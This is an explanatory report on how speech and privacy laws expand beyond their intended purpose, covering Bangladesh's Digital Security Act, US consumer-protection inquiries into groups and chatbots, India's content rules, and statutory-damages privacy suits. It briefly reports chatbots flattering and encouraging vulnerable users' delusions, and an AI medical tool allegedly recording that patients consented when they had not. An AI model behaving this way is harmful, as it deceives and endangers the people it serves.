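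Bangladesh has better records of who filed the cases. Its government presented the Digital Security Act of 2018 as protection for citizens online. The law allowed prison terms of up to three years for "offensive" or false information meant to annoy or humiliate someone, seven for information that worsens law and order, and ten for propaganda against the country's liberation war or founding father. Police could arrest without a warrant, and 14 of the 20 provisions on offences gave the accused no right to bail.

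*The Ordeal* (Riaz, 2024) reports on a database of cases compiled by the Centre for Governance Studies, a think tank in Dhaka. From October 2018 to September 2023, it recorded 1,436 cases, 4,520 accused people and 1,549 arrests. The researchers could find an occupation for 1,534 of the accused, about a third. Of these, 495 were politicians, 451 were journalists and 138 were students. At least 28 of the accused were under eighteen.

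| Who filed the case | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ruling-party members and affiliates | 263 |
| Police and other security agencies | 189 |
| Government officials | 65 |
| Other identified complainants | 342 |
| Complainant unknown | 577 |

Members of the Awami League, then the ruling party, and its youth and student wings filed 263 cases, while members of the main opposition party filed three. Ruling-party supporters brought 92 of the 190 cases alleging defamation of the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina. Riaz notes that some complaints were not political and came from victims of sexual harassment, bullying or invasions of privacy, harms a law like this could usefully address.

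The law minister told parliament that there had been 7,001 cases by January 2023, about five times as many as the database contains. Researchers are more likely to hear of a case against a journalist than one between quarrelling neighbours, so the database's occupational shares probably exaggerate how political the typical case was. Press attention is a weaker explanation for the gap between 263 and three, since an opposition activist who filed a police complaint against a minister would also have made the news. Opposition supporters may have expected the police to turn them away, which would be a form of selective enforcement.

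Very few of these cases ended in a verdict. Khanna and Epps (2025) examined 222 of them, against 396 journalists, and found one conviction that still stood. The Daily Star's *Cases Under DSA* reports that cases had closed for only 2% of the accused in an earlier version of the database. Arrest, the loss of a phone or laptop and months in jail were the punishment. Khadijatul Kubra was seventeen when she hosted an online talk show that the authorities thought provocative. She spent over a year in detention before courts acquitted her. Riaz (2021) describes a farmer who went into hiding after someone accused him of influencing a false Facebook post, although he did not own a smartphone.

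Recorded cases fell from 477 in 2021 to 254 in 2022, although the law's text did not change. The drop followed American sanctions on an elite Bangladeshi police unit in December 2021. The timing is only suggestive, but if foreign pressure did cause the drop, many of the earlier cases were discretionary.

### American consumer-protection law and speech

American officials have no Section 66A, but they can use consumer-protection law. The FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce, and every state has a similar law. The wording fits dishonest sellers, but it can also reach advocacy groups, because most of them ask for donations or give advice. Investigators can demand documents long before a judge decides whether anyone broke the law, and answering a demand costs much more than sending one.

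In 2023 New Jersey's attorney general, a Democrat, subpoenaed First Choice, a group of anti-abortion pregnancy centres, for records that would identify its donors. His office was investigating whether the centres had misled clients and donors. In spring 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled for First Choice, reasoning that demands for such private information discourage activity the government dislikes.

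A judge soon applied the ruling to Republican officials. In January 2026 the FTC, under Ferguson, demanded that WPATH, a transgender health nonprofit it later sued, hand over all communications with outsiders about developing its treatment guidelines, as well as future documents. In May, Judge James Boasberg found that members' fear of speaking openly was real and that WPATH would probably succeed on that part of its claim, in a passage quoted by Techdirt.

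The FTC says it has always pursued health claims that lack proper evidence, and that the guidelines misled clinicians and families about treatment for minors. Critics point to Ferguson's one-page pitch for the chairmanship, which promised action against providers of transgender care and listed it under free speech and fighting "wokeness". The pitch is decent evidence that Ferguson chose the target before seeing any investigation's findings, but it doesn't prove that the guidelines' claims were sound. The evidence a judge has weighed makes the demand for members' communications look like viewpoint targeting. The lawsuit, though, depends on whether medical guidelines count as commercial claims. If they do, many other professional bodies could face similar suits from a future FTC with different politics.

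The agency's dispute with Media Matters, a liberal press watchdog, is similar. Media Matters had reported that advertisements on X appeared beside pro-Nazi posts. In May 2025 the FTC demanded its records, saying it was investigating whether groups had organised illegal advertising boycotts. A federal judge blocked the demand that August as probably retaliatory. The FTC's theory isn't absurd, because competition law does forbid some boycotts, but publishing an unflattering article is very different from organising a boycott.

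The FTC got further by settlement. In June 2025 it let the advertising company Omnicom buy its rival Interpublic on condition that the merged firm not agree with others to steer advertising away from publishers because of their politics. The agency said this protected competition and left each client free to choose where to advertise. Critics saw it as a favour to conservative media. The companies wanted to merge, so they had no reason to challenge the condition in court.

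### Inquiries into what chatbots answer

In July 2025 Missouri's Republican attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to demand internal records on how the companies shape their chatbots' responses. Somebody had asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism, and three had put Donald Trump last. Bailey called the answers misleading and said they might break the state's consumer-protection law. Microsoft received a letter even though its chatbot had declined to produce a ranking.

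Bailey's best argument was that companies sell chatbots as sources of neutral fact, so a hidden bias would make the advertising false. If a company promised neutrality and secretly instructed its model to favour one party, that would be an ordinary deception case. But Bailey's evidence was the chatbots' answers, and a ranking of presidents is an opinion that no court can check against the facts. It is also hard to imagine him sending the same letter if the chatbots had ranked Joe Biden last. Bailey left for a senior post at the FBI two months later, and no lawsuit appears to have followed.

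Democrats have questioned chatbots' output too. In 2023 the FTC under Lina Khan, a Biden appointee, opened an inquiry into OpenAI that covered false or disparaging statements ChatGPT had made about real people. In August 2024 five state election chiefs, most of them Democrats, complained to Elon Musk that Grok was wrongly telling people that ballot deadlines had passed. Grok then began referring users with such questions to an official voting site. In December 2025 dozens of attorneys general from both parties warned AI companies that "sycophantic and delusional" answers could violate state law, after reports that chatbots had encouraged vulnerable users' delusions.

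A question about a ballot deadline has a correct answer, and a voter who gets a wrong one can lose their vote. The OpenAI inquiry is harder to classify, because "disparaging" covers true statements as well as false ones. Missouri's letters are the clearest example here of targeting by viewpoint. But companies can respond to any such inquiry by having the chatbot refuse the topic, as easily as a platform deletes a doubtful post.

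### How powers grow after enactment

Legislators often widen a law by amendment, as Congress did with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Officials in Bangladesh seldom used the country's 2006 internet law until a 2013 amendment added harsher penalties and arrests without warrant to its Section 57. Cases then rose sharply. After years of criticism, the government replaced Section 57 with the Digital Security Act, which split the old offence into several new ones, some with longer sentences. A 2023 law replaced that act but kept its offences and mainly reduced the penalties. The law minister said that, to stop abuse of the law, "we have changed its name".

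The 2023 law made most offences bailable, and the think tank's tracker recorded 71 cases in about 17 months, or roughly four a month, down from 24 a month before. Khanna and Epps warn that the interim government's 2025 ordinance still punishes religious or communal hate speech that "creates anxiety", which gives the next government wide discretion.

Courts can widen a power without any amendment to the statute. Section 69A of India's Information Technology Act lets the government block "information", and officials had mostly used it on individual posts, accounts and sites. In June 2026 the Delhi High Court upheld an order blocking the whole of Telegram, a messaging app, around a re-run of the national medical entrance exam. The Act defines information to include software and databases, so it is plausible to read the term as covering a whole platform. Kabir Singh (2026), in *From Post To Platform*,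 accepts that reading of the text but finds no limiting principle in the judgment. Saruparia (2026), in *When 'Information' Swallowed Platform*, adds that the reasoning will outlast the emergency, so later governments can cite it to block other platforms.

Regulators also apply existing duties to new technology. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 mainly covers search engines and services where users see what other users post. After people made chatbots imitating two dead British teenagers, the regulator Ofcom explained in November 2024 that the Act covered chatbots that users create and share, as well as AI tools that search several websites. A chatbot that only talked with one user at a time and did not search websites could fall outside it. In February 2026, after Grok users had posted large numbers of sexualised images of real people on X, the prime minister, Keir Starmer, promised to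 bring all chatbots under the Act's duties on illegal content.

This extension is close to the law's original purpose of protecting people, especially children, from illegal and harmful material online. It resembles the Maryland court's decision that a phone video is a film. But Parliament designed the duties around posts that strangers can see, so in practice they fit one-to-one conversations less well. A company that has to apply them to those conversations will have a reason to read them.

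### Imitation abroad

Governments also borrow laws from each other. In *The Digital Berlin Wall* (2019), Jacob Mchangama and Joelle Fiss counted at least 13 countries that had adopted or proposed laws broadly similar to Germany's NetzDG within about two years of its passage. Most of those countries protected speech less than Germany did. Mchangama runs the Future of Free Speech and is a committed opponent of such laws.

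Their count establishes resemblance and timing, but to show imitation, someone in the borrowing country has to mention the original. Human Rights Watch reported in early 2018 that Russia, Singapore and the Philippines had cited the German law as a positive example for new proposals. Politicians in Turkey's ruling party also pointed to Germany when they passed a social media law in 2020. Vietnam's 2018 cybersecurity law has a 24-hour removal deadline like Germany's, but imitation is only alleged there, since a one-party state could have chosen a short deadline without a German model.

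Even when a government openly cites the German law, that doesn't prove the German law caused its own. Russia had been blocking websites since 2012, before NetzDG existed. A government may cite Germany mostly because that makes European criticism awkward. The limits that foreign drafters left out matter more. NetzDG applied to offences already in the German criminal code, and independent courts could review the fines. Countries that copied the deadlines and penalties without those limits copied the parts most likely to cause over-removal.

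The origins of Section 66A are better documented. In *Shreya Singhal*, the Indian Supreme Court traced its wording to a 1935 British post office law that punished grossly offensive telephone calls. Seventy years later, wording meant to stop people pestering someone by telephone governed what anyone in India could post to the public.

### India's synthetic-media rules

In February 2026 the Indian government issued rules on "synthetically generated information", its term for artificial audio or video that seems real. Services must label it, and the largest platforms must ask uploaders whether their material is synthetic and check the answer. Routine editing is exempt. Sexual deepfakes and fraudulent videos of celebrities had become a serious problem in India, and labeling is a fairly light burden on everyone else.

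The rules also give platforms three hours, down from 36, to obey a court or government removal order. That deadline applies to any unlawful material, including material made without AI. For complaints about intimate images, the limit fell from 24 hours to two. The government argues, correctly, that a fake can reach millions of people within hours. But most of the companies in Rishabh Dara's Indian experiment removed too much even when they had 36 hours to decide.

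The orders often have little to do with deepfakes. Ashwine Kumar Singh (2026) reports in *'Bid to eliminate the messenger'* that officials have been using Section 79(3)(b) of the Information Technology Act to remove posts by journalists, activists and political parties. That section sets out when an intermediary loses its safe harbour. X argued in court that the section was never meant to be a separate power to order removals, and lost in September 2025. There is no complete public record of the orders, so nobody outside government knows how many concern synthetic media. The rules also don't require anyone to tell affected users, so a journalist whose post disappears within three hours may not know whether the platform or the state was responsible. A High Court held in October 2026 that natural justice does require users to be told, according to Hindustan Times' *In spotlight after HC ruling*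 (2026).

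## How private lawsuits apply old statutes to new conduct

An agency with a small staff has to leave most violations alone, but private lawyers can bring any claim that seems likely to pay. Some of these suits seek compensation for severe injuries, as Backpage's victims did when they sued Salesforce. But several American privacy statutes let people collect damages without showing that they lost anything, and lawyers have used those statutes against technology that no legislator had seen when the statutes were passed.

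Legislators had good reason to set fixed damages, because someone whose viewing habits or phone calls leak to a stranger has been wronged but can seldom put a dollar figure on the harm. If the law paid only for proven losses, hardly anyone would sue.

### How small claims become large ones

A defendant's exposure, meaning the most it could have to pay, is:

exposure = people × violations per person × damages per violation

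When a statute sets damages per violation, the total does not depend on the plaintiffs' actual loss. If a company breaks a rule once for each of 100,000 users and the statute sets damages at $1,000 per violation, the company could owe $100 million even if no user lost money. In a class action, one plaintiff can sue on behalf of all 100,000, and the lawyers usually take their fee from the total.

Computers make both the number of people affected and the number of violations per person large. A shop assistant who gossips about a customer's purchases commits one violation, but a line of code on a website can cause one for every visitor on every visit.

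Suppose a company faces a $100 million claim, thinks it has a 95% chance of winning, and would spend $2 million on a full defence. Fighting would cost it $7 million on average (5% of $100 million, plus $2 million), so it saves money by settling for anything less. A company worth $60 million might pay more, because losing would bankrupt it. Even a business that is certain to win saves money by settling a $35,000 claim for $10,000 if a lawyer would charge $50,000 to get the case dismissed.

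Judge Richard Posner described this pressure in 1995, in a case about haemophiliacs who had caught HIV from blood products. The manufacturers had won twelve of the first thirteen trials. A nationwide class action could have exposed them to about $25 billion in liability, and Posner expected them to settle rather than risk their companies on one jury's verdict.

Settling a doubtful claim isn't necessarily unfair. In the example, $5 million of the $7 million is the expected cost of a 5% chance of losing $100 million. Fairness depends on whether $100 million is a sensible measure of the harm, which can't be determined from a formula that ignores actual loss.

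### Video rentals and tracking pixels

In 1987 a video store clerk gave a reporter a list of 146 films rented by Supreme Court nominee Robert Bork. Congress passed the Video Privacy Protection Act the next year. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court to Clarify Meaning of "Consumer" Under VPPA* quotes the act's main rule, which forbids a "video tape service provider" to knowingly disclose "personally identifiable information" about a consumer. The act sets damages at $2,500.

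Most recent suits concern tracking pixels, which are snippets of code that report a visitor's activity to an advertising company. Michael Salazar signed up in 2022 for the newsletter of 247Sports, a college sports site owned by Paramount, and watched videos on the site. According to Balls & Strikes' *The Supreme Court's Right Flank Wants to Give You Fewer Privacy Rights* (2026), the videos carried Facebook's pixel. Salazar says that Paramount, without his consent, told Facebook what he watched.

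The Video Privacy Protection Act defines a consumer as a renter, purchaser or subscriber of "goods or services" from a video provider, and Salazar subscribed only to a newsletter. The Sixth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Ohio and Michigan, ruled against him because a newsletter is not audiovisual material. Baker Botts' *Supreme Court to Take on Definition of Consumer Under VPPA* reports that the appeals court in Washington reads the law the same way. The appeals courts in New York and Chicago had accepted newsletter subscribers as consumers.

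The Supreme Court heard *Salazar v. Paramount Global* on October 14, 2026, and appears not to have ruled by early December. Kunzelman (2026), in *Blockbuster-era law governing privacy of video rentals gets a fresh look*, reported for the Associated Press that Justice Kagan told Paramount's lawyer that companies could simply ask for consent or stop selling the data. Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Is Leaning Toward a Digital Privacy Victory*, expected a win for Salazar, but Law360's *Justices Appear Wary Of Broad Reach For Video Privacy Law* described several justices as worried about a flood of suits.

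Nobody seems to keep an official count of those suits. Paramount's lawyers say district judges have dismissed most of them. In 2025 the New York appeals court made pixel claims much harder to bring there by holding that the information disclosed must let an ordinary person identify the viewer.

Salazar's claim mostly passes the test for an on-target use. The meaning of the Act's text is in dispute, but its purpose was to stop companies from telling outsiders what their customers watch, which the pixel allegedly did. Congress also amended the Act in January 2013 to let customers consent over the internet, which would make little sense if the law covered only physical video shops. The best argument against him is that Congress was protecting customers of video businesses, and that someone who signs up for a free email is not such a customer.

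Suits against ordinary shops fail the test. In *Salazar v. Paramount Global* (2026), RILA, a retailers' association, complains of class actions over routine videos that help customers shop. A hardware store that posts a clip about a drill is not in the video business in any sense the statute's sponsors discussed, and watching the clip reveals little about a person's private tastes.

### California's wiretap law and chat windows

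California passed its Invasion of Privacy Act in 1967, when people were worried about hidden microphones and tapped telephones. Among other things, the act forbids secretly reading or trying to learn the contents of a message in transit, or helping someone do so. Victims can claim $5,000 per violation without proving a loss. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 690 (Caballero)* (2026), the legislature was responding to "new devices and techniques" for eavesdropping, and courts have long applied the act's wiretap section to the internet.

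The chat window on a shop's website often runs on another company's software. Plaintiffs in wiretap suits argue that the software company is listening in and the shop is helping it. Nora Gutierrez sued the shoe company Converse on this theory because Salesforce helped run its chat. The Ninth Circuit ruled for Converse in July 2025, in a decision that is not binding precedent. Fisher Phillips' *Federal Appeals Court Hands Out Win in Website Chat Wiretap Case* attributes the ruling partly to a lack of evidence that Salesforce had read her messages or tried to.

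One of the three judges, Jay Bybee, added that legislators had updated other parts of the Act for cordless and mobile phones but never this part, and that judges should not update it for them. A federal trial judge, Vince Chhabria, called the Act's language "a total mess" and asked the legislature to start again.

### When the listener is an AI

The defence that nobody read the messages is weaker when an AI system processes every word. Eliza Taylor phoned a Domino's that used an AI ordering assistant made by ConverseNow. Wilson Sonsini's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025) reports that a federal judge let her wiretap claim go ahead in August 2025. She alleged that ConverseNow used customers' calls to improve its own system, so it was arguably doing more than answering calls for the restaurant.

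Some judges require evidence that the vendor used the conversation for its own ends, while others ask only whether it could have. In November 2025 a San Diego judge took the second view in a case against Invoca, whose AI analyses customers' calls. Two months later an Illinois judge dismissed a similar claim under the federal wiretap law against the phone company RingCentral, because transcribing calls was part of the service it sold. Farley and Saladrigas (2026), in *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground*, expect plaintiffs to respond by choosing states with stricter laws.

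In August 2026, a judge refused to dismiss wiretap claims against the AI notetaker Otter.ai. The plaintiffs say it recorded people in online meetings without their consent and kept the conversations to train its models (Baird Holm, *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal*, 2026). The judge dismissed some other claims, including one for unauthorised computer access. Courts now face similar claims against ChatGPT and Grok (Dinzeo, *AI changes the conversation around California's wiretap law*, 2026).

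These are all early rulings, in which the judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true. They show which theories can get past the first stage, and getting that far is often enough to produce a settlement.

Whether an AI suit fits the statute's original purpose depends on who obtains the conversation. The 1967 legislators were worried about uninvited listeners. A company that secretly keeps a caller's words to build its own product is close to that, and so is a clinic that records patients without asking. In two recent suits, patients say an AI tool recorded their appointments without consent and wrote in their notes that they had consented. The theory in Gutierrez's case does not fit that purpose, because the customer chose to write to the shop and there was no sign that anyone else read the message.

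### Plumbers with pen registers

The most common website claims in California rely on a newer section of the Act, which bans the use of a pen register without a court order. A pen register is a device that records the numbers dialled from a telephone, but not the conversation. California passed the ban in 2015, mainly to give police and judges clear rules. The section's definition of a pen register covers any "device or process" that records "addressing" information. Every visitor's computer sends its internet address to the website, and advertising software often passes that address on, so plaintiffs argue that the software is an illegal pen register.

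Most federal judges have let these claims proceed, and most state judges have rejected them. The committee's analysts thought both readings reasonable but slightly preferred the federal judges' reading, because courts had already applied a similar federal law to the internet before 2015.

The Alliance for Legal Fairness, a business group that was lobbying to change the law, says suits under the Act rose from about 600 in early 2025 to 4,000 by mid-2026. The law firm ArentFox Schiff, in *CIPA Plaintiffs Target Cookie Banners*, counts more than 1,000 in 2025, which is compatible with the 4,000 figure but doesn't confirm it. Neither count separates pen-register claims from the rest.

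The alliance also described a Los Angeles lawyer who sent demands to about 40 plumbing and heating companies around Sacramento on behalf of one client, also a lawyer. Neither lawyer had been a customer. Ortiz (2026) reported in *How Silicon Valley used Main Street's outrage against California privacy law* that a family solar-panel business learned in May 2026 that someone was suing it for more than $35,000.

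These suits fail the test, even if the federal judges have read the words correctly. The records of the 2015 bill discuss police surveillance of telephones and never mention websites. California also has a modern privacy statute written for online tracking, which exempts most small companies. Lawyers used the pen-register section to sue businesses that legislators had exempted from that statute.

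On September 30, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a bill that lets only the attorney general bring pen-register claims over websites and apps. The bill, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 690* (2026), also applies to pending suits filed in the two years before it takes effect. Plaintiffs' lawyers have already begun shifting to the wiretap section, the state's computer-crime law and claims over false cookie banners, according to *Newsom Signs SB 690 as Privacy Plaintiffs Shift to New Theories* (Pan, Kiefer and Landis, 2026). These claims are harder to prove, so plaintiffs will probably leave alone some of the businesses that received form letters.

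### Illinois and the price of a fingerprint

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008, after Pay By Touch, a company that let shoppers pay with a fingerprint, went bankrupt and people feared that somebody would buy its database. The Act requires companies to get written consent before they collect fingerprints, voiceprints or face scans. A careless violation costs $1,000 and a reckless one $5,000. In 2019, in a case about a theme park that had scanned a fourteen-year-old's thumb, the Illinois Supreme Court held that a person can sue without showing any injury beyond the violation itself. Lawyers have since filed well over a thousand suits, many of them against employers whose staff clock in with a fingerprint.

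Latrina Cothron managed a restaurant for the hamburger chain White Castle, where staff scanned a fingerprint to see their pay stubs. She said the company did not ask for her consent until 2018, ten years after Illinois passed its biometric privacy law. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court held 4–3 that every scan was a separate violation. White Castle estimated that it could owe 9,500 workers more than $17 billion, which is equivalent to roughly 1,800 scans per worker at $1,000 each.

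The majority said that trial judges could award less than the maximum. It found no sign that legislators meant the law to bankrupt anyone, and invited them to review it. Bloomberg Law reported that new filings rose 65% in the months after the decision. White Castle eventually settled for about $9.4 million, less than a thousandth of its estimate.

In August 2024 Illinois amended the Act. A company that repeatedly collects the same fingerprint from the same person by the same method now owes that person for one violation at most. At $1,000 per worker, White Castle's exposure would be $9.5 million.

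The amendment removed only one multiplier from the formula. A company that takes face scans from 100,000 people without consent still faces $100 million in liability, so the Act remains attractive to plaintiffs with a large class. The plaintiffs suing Otter.ai, for example, brought a claim over their voices in a case that began a year after the amendment.

Filing counts are weak evidence of what the cap achieved. Federal courts usually take class actions like these only if more than $5 million is at stake, which at $1,000 per person now requires more than 5,000 people. Smaller cases would therefore move to state courts, and federal filings would fall even if the total did not. Employers had also spent years handing out consent forms, so there were fewer violations left to find. The rise in filings after *Cothron* is more informative because it came quickly, and the damages for violations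 had changed while the law's requirements had not.

The suits against employers applied the Act to its intended targets. Its definition of consent specifically mentions employees, so legislators plainly had workplaces in mind. The $17 billion resulted from a flaw in the penalty, not from applying the Act to the wrong people. But the penalty also had an unintended effect on lawful products. Sony does not sell its robot dog, Aibo, in Illinois, because the dog recognises faces and the company would need written consent from everyone it learns to recognise.

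### Rights that nobody else enforces

Texas has a similar biometric law, passed in 2009, but only its attorney general can sue. The state first sued under it in 2022, over the face recognition that Facebook's parent company, Meta, had used to tag people in photographs. Illinois users had sued over the same feature in 2015 and settled for $650 million before Texas filed. Texas got $1.4 billion in 2024, so an attorney general who sues can recover more than a class of users, but the first case came thirteen years after the law passed.

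Private suits have also reached companies that few people would defend. Clearview AI built a face-recognition database from photographs it copied from the internet and sold access to the police. ZwillGen's *Old Statutes, New Targets* (2026) reports that the possible damages under the Illinois law exceeded the company's value, so the plaintiffs accepted a 23% stake, worth about $51.75 million. In California, a jury found against Meta in 2025 for collecting what women had entered in Flo, a period-tracking app that had promised to keep the information private. The jury applied the part of the 1967 Act that protects confidential conversations.

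Privacy groups opposed California's new bill because it leaves pen-register claims to an attorney general with too few resources. The bill's sponsors pointed out that the attorney general had never used the 1967 Act against online activity, and they took this as a sign that the Act didn't apply there. It could equally be a sign that nobody would enforce the Act without private suits, which gives the privacy groups' worry some support. Some of the new chatbot laws let users sue because of a similar concern about enforcement.

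The sponsors' strongest claim is that in 64 health-related class actions under the California law, lawyers' fees averaged more than $2 million a case, while class members received an average of $17.67 each. Such suits may still be useful, since a company that has to pay millions may stop what it was doing. But the small payments mean that the lawyers, who have the most to gain, choose the defendants.

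Plaintiffs' lawyers seem to choose defendants based on how much they have to prove. Suits over confidential conversations require a plaintiff to show that people reasonably expected privacy, and few have been filed. Pen-register claims required little more than a visit to a website, so lawyers could send the same letter to 40 plumbers.

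## Which safeguards have limited mission creep

Plaintiffs' lawyers in California sent the most demands under the provision that required the least proof, so an obvious safeguard is to make enforcers prove more. Lawmakers can also give the accused a way to respond, require independent approval of each case, or let a power expire unless the legislature renews it.

Good evidence about these safeguards is rare because it requires a legislature or court to add or remove one and somebody to count the misuse before and after. The evidence is strong when the count changed sharply at that point and nothing else explains the change well. It is mixed when other things changed too, or when the safeguard worked only for some people. It is absent for several popular safeguards because nobody kept count.

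### Proof of what the defendant knew

Eleazar Smith sold books in Los Angeles, where a city ordinance made it a crime to keep an obscene book in a shop even if the owner didn't know what was in it. In *Smith v. California* (1959) the US Supreme Court overturned his conviction. Justice William Brennan reasoned that a bookseller who faces jail for any book on the shelf will stock only those he has inspected, so customers will lose lawful books along with obscene ones. In terms of the removal rule for platforms, a knowledge requirement cuts *e*, the chance of punishment, to almost nothing for items the seller has never looked at. Brennan's argument is good, but there are no data to test it because nobody counted the books in Los Angeles shops before and after the ruling.

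In 2017 an Islamic State gunman killed Nawras Alassaf at an Istanbul nightclub. His relatives sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a 2016 law against "knowingly providing substantial assistance" to terrorists, arguing that the companies knew the group used their sites and did too little about it. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against the family in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that knowing there are terrorists among billions of users is very different from taking part in an attack.

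*Taamneh* changed fewer outcomes than its fame suggests, since most appeals courts had already rejected similar suits on other grounds. The trafficking cases that followed FOSTA are a better test of a knowledge requirement. The claim against Reddit failed because the plaintiffs could not show actual knowledge, while the suit against Salesforce survived under a "should have known" standard. The allegations against the two companies were quite different, but the cases are still strong evidence that requiring actual knowledge ends private suits early.

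A knowledge requirement does little to reduce platforms' fear of liability. FOSTA's new crime required intent, yet Craigslist still closed its personal ads. A complaint can also give a platform the required knowledge. After someone reports a picture as unlawful, the platform can hardly claim ignorance, so it again has to guess whether the picture is lawful.

Requiring proof of a defendant's mental state hurts victims, because they seldom have proof of what the defendant was thinking. Over two years, Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer in Colorado who never replied, including one telling her to die. She stopped walking alone and cancelled performances. A jury convicted him after the judge told it to consider how a reasonable person would take the messages. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court set the conviction aside because prosecutors had not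 proved that he was at least reckless about frightening her.

### Narrow offences with exceptions

In 2014 Arizona made it a crime to distribute a nude picture of anyone without that person's consent. Booksellers, press photographers and a newspaper company sued. The law's wording covered art books and the photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. The state soon agreed not to enforce the law. In 2016 legislators narrowed the offence to pictures that the person shown could reasonably expect to stay private, sent with intent to harm that person.

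Illinois and Minnesota drafted their laws more carefully from the start, and courts upheld both. In *People v. Austin* (2019), Bethany Austin had found sexual pictures of a neighbour among her fiancé's messages. After the engagement ended, he told relatives that she was to blame, and she replied with a letter that included four of the pictures. The Illinois Supreme Court reinstated the criminal charge against her by five votes to two. Under the Illinois statute, prosecutors must show that a reasonable person would have known that the image was private and that the person shown had not consented to sharing it. The statute exempts images that serve a lawful public purpose and images of people who exposed themselves in public.

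Austin was not the usual vengeful ex-boyfriend, and she said she was defending her reputation. But the woman's pictures reached people the woman had not chosen to show them to, which is the harm the law was passed to prevent. The judges refused to add a requirement of malice.

Michael Casillas was much closer to the stereotype. He used a former girlfriend's passwords to find a sexual video of her and threatened to release it, and it reached 44 people. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), Minnesota's highest court upheld the state's law even under strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, partly because of the law's seven exemptions. One of them covers medical treatment, but the state's newer nudification ban has no such exemption.

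These cases are strong evidence that narrow wording helps a law survive in court, but there is no good evidence about how it affects everyday charging. Nearly every state now has an intimate-image law, and the wording varies, so researchers could compare whom prosecutors charge under broad and narrow versions. Nobody seems to have done this. Arizona's first version isn't useful for this comparison because the state stopped enforcing it within months.

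Each extra element also lets some offenders avoid conviction. In *State v. VanBuren* (2019), a Vermont woman had opened a man's Facebook account, found nude pictures that another woman had sent him, and posted them publicly with the other woman's name. The state's highest court upheld the statute but dismissed the charge because prosecutors could not show that the victim had a relationship with the man that would justify expecting privacy. Requiring intent to harm may exclude even more cases. In a 2017 survey by the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a victims' group, about four in five people who admitted sharing such images said they had not meant to hurt the person. Although they had an obvious motive to say this, a prosecutor would still have to disprove it.

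### Answering a false complaint

A user who sends a counter-notice under American copyright law must swear under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake, give a name and address, and accept that a federal court can hear the dispute. The service must then put the material back 10 to 14 business days later unless the complainant sues.

The online services that Urban and colleagues interviewed said they rarely received counter-notices, which let uploaders contest takedowns under US copyright law. People also seldom use the simpler dispute process in Content ID, YouTube's private matching system. In the first half of 2021, Content ID made about 722 million claims. Uploaders disputed about 0.5% of them and won roughly 60% of those disputes. The undisputed claims include correct ones, mistakes nobody noticed and mistakes that uploaders didn't think were worth disputing.

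Copyright law also penalises false takedown notices, but only if the sender knowingly misrepresents the facts. In 2007 Stephanie Lenz posted a 29-second video of her toddler dancing to a Prince song, and Universal Music had YouTube take it down. She sent a counter-notice, YouTube restored the video after about six weeks, and she sued Universal for misrepresentation. In *Lenz v. Universal* (2015) the Ninth Circuit held that a copyright owner must consider fair use before complaining. But the owner only needs an honest belief that the use isn't fair, even if that belief is unreasonable. The parties settled in 2018, so no court decided whether Universal had broken the rule.

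Few other cases have got as far. In a large study of takedown requests sent to Google in 2013, more than a quarter had some doubtful feature. The penalty was already fifteen years old by then, and nobody knows how many doubtful requests there would have been without it, so there is no evidence that it deters anybody. The evidence for counter-notices is mixed, because they restore material only for the few people who send them.

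The Take It Down Act has neither safeguard, and copying the counter-notice directly would be dangerous. A man who had posted pictures of his former wife could get them back online by signing a form, unless she went to federal court within two weeks. The form would have to include the uploader's address, so a stalker could file a false complaint about a picture a sex worker had posted of herself and learn her address if she contested it. Keeping disputed images offline until a neutral reviewer decided would protect both women better, but it would require funding for the reviewer.

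### Appeals to an outside body

Since 2024, social media users in the European Union have been able to take a platform's decision to a certified outside body under Article 21 of the Digital Services Act. The platform pays most of the cost, and the rulings do not bind it. Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, the largest body for which there are detailed figures, received nearly 10,000 disputes in its first ten months, according to its *Transparency Report* (2025), and more than 24,000 in the year to March 2026.

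Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases in which it saw the disputed content, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). The rate was 52% for posts the platform had removed, 63% for posts it had left up after a complaint, and 35% for suspended accounts. User Rights, a similar body in Berlin, found 84.4% of platform decisions unjustified in 2025.

None of these figures is the platforms' error rate, because people appeal when they think they will win. Let *q* be the share of all decisions that are wrong, and *k* how many times likelier people are to appeal a wrong decision than a right one. Then:

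overturn rate = *qk* / (*qk* + 1 − *q*)

If platforms are wrong 5% of the time and users are twenty times as likely to appeal a wrong decision as a correct one, reviewers will overturn about 51% of appeals. If platforms are wrong 35% of the time and users are only twice as likely to appeal a wrong decision, reviewers will overturn about 52%. The published overturn rate for removals is consistent with both cases.

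The results also depend on who appeals. Three campaign groups that went looking for bad posts supplied more than a thousand of the reviewed disputes over posts left up, and the Appeals Centre agreed with them 68% of the time. Reviewers also never see many of the mistakes, because platforms can concede as soon as a case opens, which is how 35.8% of completed cases at User Rights were settled.

Missing files distort the rates even more. Platforms supplied no content in 72% of the Appeals Centre's decisions, and it then ruled for the user by default. It leaves these decisions out of its overturn rate, which would be 88% if they were included. User Rights does include such cases. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that 66% of User Rights' decisions on restricted content rested on missing information. Some of these researchers work for User Rights, but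 they report its weaknesses fairly openly. YouTube said it withheld files because the Appeals Centre lacked safeguards for users' private data, according to The Sun (Malaysia)'s *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*.

Platforms' own appeals systems handle far more cases. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that platforms reversed about 30% of 165 million contested decisions over two years. *DSA appeals*, a personal blog post by Maynard that uses the platforms' filings, puts the rate for the second half of 2025 at 39.1% of decided complaints. That rate covers only companies that chose to report outcomes, so it excludes Google Search, which logged 17.8 million complaints in that period without disclosing how they ended.

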